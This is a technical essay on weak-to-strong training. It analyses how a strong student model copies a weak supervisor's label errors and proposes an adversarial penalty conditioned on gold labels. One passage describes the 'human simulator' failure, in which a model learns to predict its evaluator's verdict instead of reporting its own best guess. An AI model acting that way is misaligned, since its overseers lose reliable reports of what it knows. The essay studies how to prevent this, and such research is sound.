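# Training a student not to copy its weak supervisor: adversarial penalties that condition on the true label

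## Weak labels, a few true labels, and what the student may learn from them

Most machine-learning systems learn from labeled examples. A person or another program supplies an answer for each input, and training adjusts the system until its own answers come close to those. This method normally assumes that the supplied answers are correct, but in weak-to-strong training, a capable model (the student) learns from a less capable model or person (the weak supervisor) who gets some of the labels wrong. Researchers study this setup mainly as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people would have to train systems that know more about a task than they do. It also describes any project that can afford cheap labels for every example but expert labels for only a few.

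The student may learn the supervisor's errors along with the task. One possible remedy comes from algorithmic fairness, the study of how to keep predictions from depending on attributes such as sex or race. It adds a second network that predicts the supervisor's label from the student's output, and penalizes the student when that prediction succeeds. Whether this is worth doing depends on what students actually learn from faulty labels.

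### A running example

Suppose the task is to judge whether a snippet of code is correct. There are 10,000 snippets, half of them correct and half faulty. A small language model labels them all and is right 80% of the time in each half. Its answer on a snippet X is the weak label, W. An expert has determined the true label, Y, for 400 snippets drawn at random. These form the gold set, the only snippets on which we can compare W with Y. The other 9,600, which have only weak labels, are the unlabeled inputs. The student is a larger model whose output on X is f(X), or f for short.

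Sorting the gold set by true label and weak label gives four cells. With these numbers, we expect about 160 correct snippets that the supervisor passed, 40 correct ones that it rejected, 160 faulty ones that it rejected and 40 faulty ones that it passed. The supervisor is therefore wrong on only about 80 of the 400 snippets.

### The truth, or a model of the supervisor

A student could learn to predict whether code is correct, or it could learn to predict which label this particular supervisor would give. The two predictions agree on the roughly 8,000 snippets that the supervisor labels correctly. On the other 2,000 or so, a student that gives the true answer contradicts the weak label, and training counts this as a mistake. A perfect model of the supervisor would therefore fit all 10,000 labels, about 2,000 more than a perfect judge of code would. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization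 with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) observes that when a student's training target is the teacher's output, the optimum is the weak model itself or something derived from it.

The strength of the pull depends on whether the supervisor's errors follow a pattern. If the supervisor mislabels one snippet in five at random, the true label is still the most common one in any group of similar snippets, so the student fits the weak labels best by favoring the true label. If the supervisor instead rejects every long snippet, the weak label on long, correct code is always wrong, and the student fits it best by repeating the error. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that improve themselves at test time, draws the same distinction between noise that is independent of the input, which leaves the optimum unchanged up to substantial noise rates, and errors that coincide with the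 model's own failures, which reinforce those failures.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider an agent whose answers are optimal for its training objective under every shift in the distribution of inputs. They prove that if the evaluator who grades the training answers makes mistakes that the agent can learn, every such agent simulates the evaluator instead of reporting its own best guess. Paul Christiano and colleagues had earlier named this failure the human simulator. The risk remains even if the grading has no errors. If an engineer grades only code that he or she can judge, a student that predicts correctness and a student that predicts the engineer's verdict fit the grades equally well. Their predictions differ later, on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

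The theorem concerns an ideal optimizer. A real student trains on finite data, usually for a few passes, and already has much knowledge from pretraining, so how far it drifts toward copying the supervisor is an empirical question.

### Measuring what the student has taken over

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits and is defined as H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), summed over the possible values of W. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. In the example, half the weak labels are "correct", so W has one bit. Once the true label Y is known, the two values of W have probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the entropy drops to 0.72 bits. Those 0.72 bits are entirely about the supervisor's errors, because the only remaining uncertainty is whether the supervisor got the label right.

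The conditional mutual information, I(f;W|Y), is the number of those bits that the student's output supplies:

I(f;W|Y) = H(W|Y) − H(W|Y,f).

It is zero exactly when f and W are independent given Y. Even then, f and W can be strongly correlated overall. Two reviewers who read the same code separately will often agree, because both respond to the code. But if their mistakes are unrelated, then among the correct snippets one reviewer's verdict does not help predict the other's, and the same holds among the faulty ones. Fairness researchers call this condition equalized odds, with a protected attribute in place of W. The equalized-odds gap is a simple measure of departure from it. For each true label, it is the student's rate of a given answer on inputs the supervisor got right minus its rate on inputs the supervisor got wrong, and the larger gap over the classes is reported.

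Four invented students, each behaving alike on correct and faulty code, show how these quantities relate:

| Student | Right where supervisor is right | Right where supervisor is wrong | Accuracy | Agreement with W | Equalized-odds gap | Bits about W beyond Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 100 points | 0.72 |
| Leaning | 95% | 60% | 88% | 84% | 35 points | 0.11 |
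| Even | 88% | 88% | 88% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The leaning student and the even student are equally accurate, so accuracy alone does not show whether a student has inherited the supervisor's errors. Raw agreement with the supervisor is a rough guide at best, because a perfect student agrees with the supervisor whenever the supervisor is right, which is 80% of the time. Agreement above the supervisor's own accuracy is better evidence of inherited errors, because in this example a student whose errors are unrelated to the supervisor's cannot agree with it that often.

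A last measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), depends only on accuracy. If the same large model would reach 95% after training on true labels, a weakly trained student at 88% has closed 8 of the 15 points between the supervisor's 80% and that ceiling, so its PGR is 53%.

### Agreement with the supervisor's errors in 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced PGR and the experimental setting in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those weak labels, and trained a copy of the larger model on true labels as the ceiling. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language-classification datasets, all converted to binary classification, as well as chess puzzles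 and predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Later systems are far more capable than these models, so the scores are dated, but the measurements of error-copying bear directly on the case for a penalty.

Students trained with plain fine-tuning often agreed with their supervisors at rates noticeably above the supervisors' accuracy, which is the pattern of the leaning student in the table. But larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate and were trained without early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find the errors of smaller pretrained models hard to fit, at least with limited data.

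The fall in agreement does not by itself show that a larger student copies less. On a task with two answers, agreeing with the supervisor where it is wrong is the same as being wrong there. A larger student makes fewer errors on all inputs, so its agreement on the supervisor's errors would fall even if its tendency to copy stayed the same. The equalized-odds gap separates the two effects by also comparing with inputs that the supervisor got right.

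Training curves in the same study suggest that the student does copy its supervisor. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy on the chatbot-reply task often rose and then fell, well before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping training at peak accuracy, which requires true labels to identify, raised PGR by about 5 points on that task and by about 15 on the language datasets.

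Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of errors in the labels while holding their accuracy fixed. In one test they trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal representation of a science-question dataset. The supervisor used only the first k features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor's accuracy. When they instead trained the student on true labels flipped at random, at the same error rate, it was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, the student recovered to about that supervisor's accuracy, which means it removed the random noise but kept the systematic errors.

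A further test made imitation trivial by appending the weak label to every question, phrased as somebody's opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With an added training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, PGR fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.046 (with a wide margin of error).

This last result matters for human supervisors. Today's students may lack features for predicting what a small language model will get wrong, whereas future models will probably represent human judgment very well. Burns and colleagues list this as one way their setup differs from the problem it is meant to model, and it seems to me the most serious one for anyone hoping that larger students will avoid their supervisors' errors without help.

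### When students inherit errors: work from 2025 and 2026

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists earlier explanations of how a student avoids its teacher's errors. They rely on the student's greater capacity, on heavier or better-chosen regularization (which limits how closely the student fits its labels), or on stopping training before the student has absorbed the errors. Under each explanation, the student inherits the errors if the required condition doesn't hold.

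For linear learners, the condition can be stated exactly. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that when training projects the labels onto what the student can represent, the student learns the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The linear classifiers of 2023 fit this account, since the larger classifier could represent every error of the smaller one. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds something similar for linear regression, where the student can filter out the teacher's noise, but the parts of the task that the teacher cannot represent limit how well the student can do. In plain ridge regression, Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*,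 find that a student can beat its teacher only if the teacher had too little regularization.

Results on training length agree with the 2023 curves. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze a small nonlinear network and find that with abundant data the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but can then lose some of that gain if it is overtrained. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the strong model too long.

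In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 supervisor–student pairs of language models on 15 of the 2023 tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Students gained less where their mistakes already resembled the supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). The weakly trained student correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong model got right after training on true labels. It missed the other 28%, which it could have learned to answer, even with the confidence term switched on. Some of that 28% may be ordinary variation between training runs, but it is a fair first estimate of how much a remedy could recover. Following the supervisor also had benefits. The weakly trained student was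 right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model trained on true labels got wrong.

Evidence from outside the weak-to-strong setting supports the same conclusion. In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. When the incorrect solutions followed one coherent rule, models of every size, including the largest, gave them at least as much weight as their frequency in the data would suggest.

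Li and Cai describe two cases that can't be told apart using unlabeled data. Training on a given supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 in one case and lowers it by 3 in the other. Adding more weak labels doesn't help distinguish the cases. Only true labels do, so the gold set matters despite its small size.

### The idea from fairness research

A fairness researcher who wants loan predictions not to depend on sex can train an adversary, a second network trained to predict the applicant's sex from the loan prediction, and penalize the predictor when the adversary succeeds. The same method can discourage a student from encoding its supervisor's label in its output, with the weak label W taking the place of sex. An unconditional penalty applies to anything f reveals about W, so it would hurt even a perfect student, whose answers match W 80% of the time. A conditional penalty applies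 only to what f reveals about W beyond what the true label Y already does, so the adversary must see Y. Burns and colleagues mention adversarial training among the methods for known biases and describe their own problem as harder because the bias is unknown, but a gold set reveals the bias on a small sample. In fairness work, the true outcome is usually recorded for every training example (the loan was repaid or it was not), and the attribute is more likely to be missing. Here W is known for all 10,000 snippets but Y for only 400, so one can compute the conditional penalty directly on only 4% of the data, while most of the evidence that such penalties work comes from fairness datasets with true labels for every example.

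## What the penalty measures, and why it conditions on the truth

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes adversaries for both kinds of penalty. For the unconditional penalty, the best adversary measures I(f;W), which is what the output reveals about the weak label. For the conditional penalty, it measures I(f;W|Y). The unconditional penalty needs no gold set and could use all 10,000 snippets, but it heavily penalizes a truthful student.

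### The cost of ignoring the truth

A perfectly truthful student outputs Y, so it reveals

I(Y;W) = H(W) − H(W|Y) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits,

and the unconditional penalty applies to all of them. A student that got a random 10% of its answers wrong would reveal only 0.173 bits and would have a lower penalty. The problem gets worse as the supervisor improves. If the supervisor were right 95% of the time, a truthful student would reveal 0.714 bits.

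The same problem arises in fairness research with demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever the outcome is correlated with the attribute. A later survey, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), repeats the objection. In lending, the outcome may or may not be correlated with the attribute, but here the true label is always correlated with the supervisor's label, because a supervisor whose labels were unrelated to the truth would be useless.

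Suppose we force the unconditional penalty to zero anyway. The truthful student passes 80% of the snippets that the supervisor passed and 20% of those that it rejected. Independence requires these rates to be equal, and each half contains 5,000 snippets, so the student has to change at least 3,000 answers from right to wrong. Its accuracy is then at most 70%, 10 points below the supervisor's, and it reaches 70% only if all of its errors are on snippets that the supervisor got right.

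In a toy experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model moved in this direction. Their predictor received a protected attribute r and a measurement u correlated with r. Ordinary training gave both a weight of about 0.7. After training against an adversary that saw only the prediction, the weight on r was about −0.6, so the predictor was subtracting r to cancel the information about r in u. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the loss of accuracy with ten invented loan applicants. A rule that approves exactly those who would repay accepts 80% of the men and 40% of the women, while a rule that equalizes the two rates is right about only eight of the ten.

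A smaller penalty doesn't help either. Students usually train on cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the student gave to the label. If those probabilities are as accurate as the output allows, the loss on the weak labels is H(W|f), which equals H(W) − I(f;W). Adding the unconditional penalty with weight μ gives

H(W) − (1 − μ) I(f;W).

So the penalty only cancels part of the training signal. At any weight below 1, the best student is still the one that fully copies its supervisor, and above 1 it is one whose output carries no information about W. No weight makes the truthful student the best.

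### What the adversary gains from the output

For the conditional penalty, the adversary receives f and Y and predicts a probability for each possible weak label. Its loss is also cross-entropy. If it uses only Y, its best prediction is the supervisor's label frequencies for the true class, which are 80% and 20% in the example, and its average loss is H(W|Y) = 0.722 bits. If it uses both f and Y, its best prediction is p(W|f,Y), and its average loss is H(W|f,Y). The difference between the two losses is the conditional mutual information, I(f;W|Y).

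Zhang and colleagues prove that if the best adversary gains nothing from f, the student satisfies equalized odds. A direct way to see this is to write the gain as an average over outputs and true labels:

H(W|Y) − H(W|f,Y) = E[D(p(W|f,Y) ‖ p(W|Y))].

D is the relative entropy between two distributions, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The average is therefore zero only if p(W|f,Y) = p(W|Y) for every combination of output and true label that occurs, which means that f and W are independent given Y. Conversely, under equalized odds the two distributions are identical, so the average is zero.

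The proof assumes the best possible adversary. Apart from sampling error, a real adversary can only underestimate I(f;W|Y), so a gain near zero may mean either that the student has stopped copying or that the adversary is too weak to detect the copying. Zhang and colleagues add that an adversary restricted to linear functions can rule out only a linear relationship.

The equalized-odds gap can also be zero when the adversary's gain is not. Consider a student that answers every snippet correctly, with 90% confidence where the supervisor was right and 60% where it was wrong. Its gap is zero because all of its answers are right, but the adversary gains the full 0.722 bits because the student's confidence completely reveals the weak label. Hardt and colleagues note that if a score satisfies equalized odds, so do any answers obtained by thresholding it. The reverse doesn't hold, so a penalty on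 the soft output is stricter than one on the answers.

For small amounts of copying, the penalty in bits shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint*, use an approximation for small dependence to reduce the design of a fair mechanism to a quadratic program. A student that errs on 9% of the snippets the supervisor got right and on 14% of those it got wrong has a gap of 5 points and a penalty of only 0.003 bits. At the same accuracy, a gap of 50 points can give a penalty of 0.269 bits, about ninety times as much. During training, the penalty therefore does very little to close the last few points of a gap.

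The adversary loss in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) avoids this. It averages the adversary's absolute error within each cell and gives all four cells equal weight. The paper proves that, for any binary classifier built on what the adversary sees, the best adversary's score is at least the sum of the classifier's gaps in the two classes. When the adversary sees only a yes-or-no answer, the score shrinks in proportion to the gap.

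### Why the weak labels then point to the truth

The conditional penalty removes a reason to copy, but it doesn't reward accuracy, because a student that answers "correct" to everything has a penalty of zero. The incentive to be accurate has to come from the weak labels, which provide it under equalized odds.

Suppose the supervisor that rejects every long snippet sees 5,000 correct snippets, of which 1,000 are long, and passes the other 4,000. Under equalized odds, the student must reject the same share of the correct snippets that the supervisor rejected as of those that it passed. If the student copies 100 of the supervisor's 1,000 errors, it gains 100 agreements with the weak labels, but it must also reject 400 of the short, correct snippets, which loses 400 agreements. The student that agrees most with the weak labels therefore copies none of these errors.

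The general argument is just as short. If f and W are independent given Y, the probability that they agree is

P(f = W) = Σ_y p(y) Σ_k P(f = k | Y = y) P(W = k | Y = y).

For each true class y, the inner sum is an average of the supervisor's label frequencies, weighted by how often the student gives each label. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so agreement is highest when the student always gives the supervisor's most common label for that class. If that label is the correct one in every class, a student that always answers correctly has the highest agreement. In the running example, agreement equals 20% plus 0.6 times the student's accuracy. A perfect student reaches 80%, one that is 90% accurate reaches 74%, and no student that satisfies the constraint can do better by copying.

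Similar theorems exist for learning from noisy labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that the truthful classifier has the highest agreement with noisy labels, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) proves a counterpart for cross-entropy. Both assume class-conditional noise, where the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Every student then satisfies equalized odds. This assumption describes most weak models poorly, and it is false for a supervisor that rejects long code. But the argument about agreement requires only that f and W be independent given Y. The penalty is meant to make the student satisfy this condition, so that the argument no longer depends on an assumption about the supervisor, which nobody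 can change.

A bound from Chen and colleagues also holds here. The margin for each class is the frequency of the correct label minus that of the most common wrong one. The student's error rate is at most the amount by which its agreement with the weak labels falls short of the maximum, divided by the smallest margin. In the example the margin is 0.6, so a student that satisfies the constraint and agrees with 77% of new weak labels, 3 points short of the maximum, is wrong at most 5% of the time.

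These statements are about the whole distribution of inputs, and a finite sample can be misleading. Chen and colleagues give an example with eight possible inputs and labels that are wrong a quarter of the time. A classifier that fits eight noisy labels, one for each input, reproduces their errors and is 75% accurate. With 32 labels, the majority label for each input is correct, so the classifier is perfect.

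### What changes under cross-entropy

A student trained on cross-entropy has to match the supervisor's label probabilities, not just its most common label. Under the constraint, its best output is the supervisor's label distribution for the true class, which is 80% "correct" and 20% "faulty" for every correct snippet in the example. Gui and colleagues derive the same output under class-conditional noise. Only the top label of this output gives the truth. The 80% describes how reliable the supervisor is and shouldn't be read as the student's confidence in its answer.

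Cross-entropy also allows an exact statement about how large the penalty has to be. With weight λ on the conditional penalty, and with both terms in bits, the total is at least

H(W|f) + λ I(f;W|Y) ≥ H(W|f,Y) + λ I(f;W|Y) = H(W|Y) + (λ − 1) I(f;W|Y).

The inequality holds because learning Y can't increase uncertainty about W on average. For any weight above 1, the right-hand side is smallest when the conditional penalty is zero, and the total can then fall to H(W|Y). Only a student that outputs the supervisor's label distribution for the true class reaches that minimum. With a weight below 1, a full copier gets a lower total, λ times H(W|Y). In theory, then, a conditional penalty with any weight above 1 would suffice if it applied to the whole distribution and the adversary were optimal.

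### Four students compared

The table shows this total for four students in the running example. The half-copier repeats half of the supervisor's errors in each class and makes no others. The independent student gets a random 10% of snippets wrong. Each loss is what the student would get if it attached the best possible probabilities to its answers.

| Student | Accuracy | Agreement with W | Loss on W (bits) | Conditional penalty (bits) | Total at weight 2 (bits) | Equalized-odds gap |
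|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 80% | 100% | 0 | 0.722 | 1.444 | 100 points |
| Half-copier | 90% | 90% | 0.469 | 0.269 | 1.007 | 50 points |
| Truthful | 100% | 80% | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Independent | 90% | 74% | 0.827 | 0 | 0.827 | 0 |

The half-copier rejects 10% of the correct snippets, and the supervisor rejected every one of those, so a rejection leaves no uncertainty about W. When the half-copier passes a correct snippet, there is a one-in-nine chance that the supervisor rejected it, which leaves 0.503 bits of uncertainty. It passes 90% of the correct snippets, so on average 0.453 of the original 0.722 bits remain. The adversary therefore gains 0.269 bits, which is the half-copier's penalty. By symmetry, the figure is the same for faulty snippets.

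The half-copier and the independent student are equally accurate, and the half-copier has a lower loss on the weak labels, so only the penalty discourages copying.

This alone doesn't make the independent student a better judge of code. The direction of further training matters more. Without a penalty, the half-copier can lower its loss from 0.469 to zero by copying the rest of the supervisor's errors, which lowers its accuracy by 10 points. At a penalty weight of 2, it lowers its total loss, penalty included, from 1.007 to 0.722 by giving up the copied errors.

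### Earlier results on fairness and faulty labels

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where the equalized odds constraint changes what a learner relies on. A protected attribute matches the true outcome slightly more often than an ordinary feature does, say 95% of the time against 90%. A learner that only minimizes errors outputs the attribute and ignores the feature. Under equalized odds, the best predictor outputs the feature instead and loses only 5 points of accuracy. But if the learner is trained without the constraint and its outputs are then corrected to satisfy equalized odds, accuracy falls to 50%, because those outputs contain nothing about the feature. It would be just as hard to correct a student that had completely copied its supervisor by adjusting only its answers.

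The nearest precedent for recovering the truth from faulty labels is *Recovering from Biased Data*, by Blum and Stangl (2019). They consider two groups with equal shares of positive cases, where the training data wrongly mark some of the disadvantaged group's positives as negative. With enough of these errors, the classifier that best fits the data rejects everyone in that group. They prove that a constraint called equal opportunity, which is equalized odds for the positive class only, restores the best classifier for the undistorted data. This works, for example, when the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and that classifier gets fewer than a quarter of the true outcomes wrong. Their theorem assumes unlimited data. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend it to arbitrary data distributions and classes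 of models, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and robust and the bias satisfies some simple conditions.

Full equalized odds fails in the same setting because Blum and Stangl check the constraint against the biased labels. Against those labels, a perfect classifier appears to make false-positive errors in the disadvantaged group and none in the other, so the constraint rules it out. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds when the constraint is checked against the true labels, because it then makes no errors in either group. The conditional penalty therefore needs the true labels in the gold set. Using the weak label in place of the true one on the other 9,600 snippets would achieve nothing, since I(f;W|W) is zero for every student.

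### Where the argument can fail

The result assumes that the student can represent the truth. If the student can't judge some snippets, and the supervisor tends to get the same ones wrong, the student's errors will reveal W even if it never copies, and the penalty will apply to those errors too.

The penalty also assumes that the supervisor labels most examples of each class correctly. Suppose half the code is correct, and the supervisor passes 95% of the correct code but also 60% of the faulty code. Its labels are still right 67.5% of the time. Among students that satisfy equalized odds, the one that agrees with the supervisor most answers "correct" to everything and reaches 77.5% agreement, while a truthful student reaches only 67.5%. Neither student is penalized, so the constraint can't correct the result.

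Cross-entropy preserves more information in this case. The best soft output would be 95% "correct" for correct code and 60% for faulty code. The top label is "correct" for both, but any cutoff between 60% and 95% would separate them, and the gold set could be used to choose one. This works whenever the supervisor's label frequencies differ between the classes, though an imperfectly trained student will confuse the classes more easily when those frequencies are closer.

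With more than two classes, the requirement is weaker than it sounds. *LiLAW* (2025), a paper on training with noisy labels, points out that most labels in a class can be wrong while the correct label is still the most common one. If a supervisor sorts faults into five types and labels one type correctly 40% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other four, each wrong label appears 15% of the time. If all the errors went to one other type, that wrong label would appear 60% of the time and the student would learn it.

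Gui and colleagues tested this condition by adding artificial label errors to a standard set of small images in ten classes. They checked whether correctly labeled images had lower training loss than mislabeled images with the same label. When the errors were spread over the classes, the two groups separated fairly well even at 60% noise, the highest level they tested. When all errors from a class went to one other class, the groups still generally separated at 30% and 40% noise, but at 50% and 60% many mislabeled images had lower loss than correctly labeled ones. The tests used class-conditional noise and no adversary, so they support only this condition, not the penalty as a whole.

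Finally, the constraint has to hold exactly and for all inputs, though small violations do little harm. In the running example, if we allow a gap of up to 10 points, the student that agrees most with the weak labels copies 10% of the supervisor's errors and is still 98% accurate. Failing to cover all inputs is much more serious. A student that answered truthfully on the 400 gold snippets and copied the weak label on the other 9,600 would have no penalty on the gold set and would agree with 99.2% of the weak labels.

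## Training the student against the adversary, step by step

As the student trains, its output changes, and so does the best way to predict W from it. The usual solution is to alternate between training the student and training the adversary. The student learns from all 10,000 snippets and the adversary only from the 400 in the gold set, so the training loop needs two streams of data.

### The loop

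Let L_W be the student's cross-entropy on the weak labels, and L_A the adversary's cross-entropy when it predicts W from f and Y. One round has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of gold snippets, run the student on them, and give its outputs and the true labels to the adversary.
2. Update the adversary's weights to lower L_A, leaving the student unchanged. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several times.
3. Draw a batch from all 10,000 snippets and compute L_W.
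4. Draw a new gold batch and compute L_A with the adversary's current weights.
5. Update the student's weights to lower L_W − λL_A, leaving the adversary unchanged.

After the last round, we discard the adversary. The student never uses the true label as an input or a target, so it can run on new snippets that have no true label.

If the adversary is optimal, subtracting λL_A has the same effect as adding the conditional penalty with weight λ, because the two differ only by λH(W|Y), which the student can't change.

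Step 5 treats the adversary as fixed, although the best adversary changes when the student does. This is harmless if the adversary has reached its lowest loss, because small changes in its weights then have no first-order effect on L_A. If it hasn't, the student's gradient can point the wrong way. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, therefore take several adversary steps for each predictor step, and report that this makes training much more stable. The adversarial baseline in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) trains its adversaries for up to 100 epochs after each epoch of the main model. Either approach takes little compute in our example, because the student doesn't change during step 2 and we can compute its 400 gold outputs once and reuse them.

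Fairness research has a precedent for the two streams. *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) proposes a training strategy that needs the protected attribute for only a small part of the data. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022), by the same researchers, applies it to a set of biographies, only 28% of which have all the protected labels. The main model trains on all the data and the adversary on the labeled part, which somewhat worsens the balance between accuracy and fairness. Their main-task labels were complete, whereas here most of the true labels are missing.

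### What one update does to an answer

The leaning student from the first table is right on 95% of the snippets that the supervisor got right and on 60% of those it got wrong. Among snippets that are actually correct, there is an 86% chance that the supervisor passed the snippet if this student answers "correct", and a 33% chance if it answers "faulty". The table shows how many bits the student saves on a snippet by answering "correct" instead of "faulty", with a penalty weight of 2.

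| Correct snippet | Saved on L_W | Saved on the penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor passed it (80% of cases) | 2.392 | −2.747 | −0.355 |
| Supervisor rejected it (20% of cases) | −2.392 | 4.579 | 2.187 |

The penalty pushes the student away from the supervisor's label in both rows, including the one where that label is right. On the snippets the supervisor passed, the net push is slightly toward the wrong answer.

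A student that learns general features can't respond to the two rows separately. A feature that makes it more likely to recognize any correct snippet lowers the loss by 0.8 × (−0.355) + 0.2 × 2.187 = 0.153 bits on average, so training strengthens it. A feature that tracks the supervisor raises the loss by 0.721 bits, so training weakens it almost five times as strongly. But a student that has memorized the gold snippets could adjust each answer separately, and might learn, at least for a while, to get easy ones wrong. Memorization is a concern with a small gold set because, if both batches hold 64 snippets, one pass over the 10,000 uses each gold snippet about 25 times in step 5 alone.

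### Two ways to turn the gradient

Gradient reversal is the simpler way to carry out steps 2 and 5. A layer between the student and the adversary passes the student's output forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. A single backward pass then gives the adversary a gradient that lowers L_A and the student one that raises it. Han and colleagues train this way. The drawback is that the adversary gets only one step per student step, unless we add extra steps for the adversary alone.

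Zhang and colleagues use a different update. In the notation of this example, with all gradients taken over the student's weights, the student moves against

∇L_W − proj(∇L_W) − α∇L_A,

where proj(∇L_W) is the component of ∇L_W that lies along ∇L_A. The projection removes from the weak-label gradient whatever would change the adversary's loss, and the last term then raises that loss at a rate set by α.

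Suppose the student has only two weights, with ∇L_W = (3, 4) and ∇L_A = (1, 0). Under plain subtraction, the student moves by (λ − 3, −4) times the step size. The adversary's loss changes in proportion to λ − 3, so if λ is below 3, the loss falls and the student helps the adversary. With the projection, the student moves by (α, −4) times the step size, and the adversary's loss rises for any positive α.

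An identity shows what the projection removes when both gradients are exact. For a student whose probabilities are as accurate as its output allows,

L_W = H(W|Y) − I(f;W|Y) + I(Y;W|f).

So the student can lower its loss on the weak labels by copying more of the supervisor's errors, which raises I(f;W|Y), or by learning more of the truth, which lowers I(Y;W|f), the information Y gives about W beyond what f gives. For the half-copier of the last section, the loss is 0.722 − 0.269 + 0.016 = 0.469 bits. Plain subtraction multiplies the copying term by λ − 1, so λ must exceed 1 for the penalty to discourage copying. The projection cancels the pull toward copying whatever its size.

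The projection can also slow learning for no benefit. If ∇L_W were (−3, 4), lowering the weak-label loss would already raise the adversary's loss, but the update would still discard the component that raises it. The gradients are also noisy because they come from different small batches. In a network with millions of weights, two such gradients may be nearly orthogonal even when training pushes the student strongly toward copying, so the projection would remove little of that push. The update is then close to plain subtraction, with α in place of λ.

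### An adversary for yes-or-no answers

Zhang and colleagues designed a very small adversary for binary labels. It first computes

s = σ((1 + |c|) σ⁻¹(f)),

where σ is the logistic function and c is a learned number. When c is large, s is close to 0 or 1, so the adversary effectively receives the student's yes-or-no answer. It then predicts W from the score

w · [s, sY, s(1 − Y)] + b,

with learned weights w and b. We can read the score as the log-odds of W, as in logistic regression.

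The true label appears here only in products with s. When s is 0, all three products are 0 and the score is b, whether Y is "correct" or "faulty". So if the student gives hard answers and sometimes rejects code of both kinds, the adversary can represent P(W|Y) only if that probability is the same for both classes. The supervisor would then be useless, whereas for ours the two probabilities are 80% and 20%.

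This lets the student lower its penalty in a way that has nothing to do with copying. If "correct" is coded as 1 and "faulty" as 0, a student that rejects everything always sends the adversary s = 0. The student's answers contain no information, so its conditional penalty should be zero. But the adversary can't use Y when s = 0, so its loss is 1 bit instead of 0.722. The measured penalty is −0.278 bits, which rewards the student. The table compares this adversary with one that can represent any relationship among the answer, Y and W.

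| Student | Total at weight 2, flexible adversary | Total at weight 2, adversary as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Independent, 90% accurate | 0.827 | 0.722 |
| Passes everything | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rejects everything | 1.000 | 0.444 |
| Copier | 1.444 | 1.444 |

With the adversary as printed, the independent student does as well as the truthful one, and a student that rejects everything does best. Rejecting everything beats answering truthfully at any weight above 1, the range in which the conditional penalty is supposed to work. Soft outputs weaken the effect, because the adversary can use Y whenever s is above zero. But at s = 0.01, its slopes for the two classes would have to differ by 277 to reproduce the difference between 80% and 20%, and such slopes would give absurd predictions for larger values of s.

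The remedy is one more term. The log-odds of W become

b₀ + b₁s + b₂Y + b₃sY,

with four coefficients for the four combinations of answer and true label. Statisticians call such a model saturated, because it can match any table of frequencies. If the answers are hard, fitting it requires only counting. Among the gold snippets with a given answer and true label, the prediction is the share that the supervisor passed.

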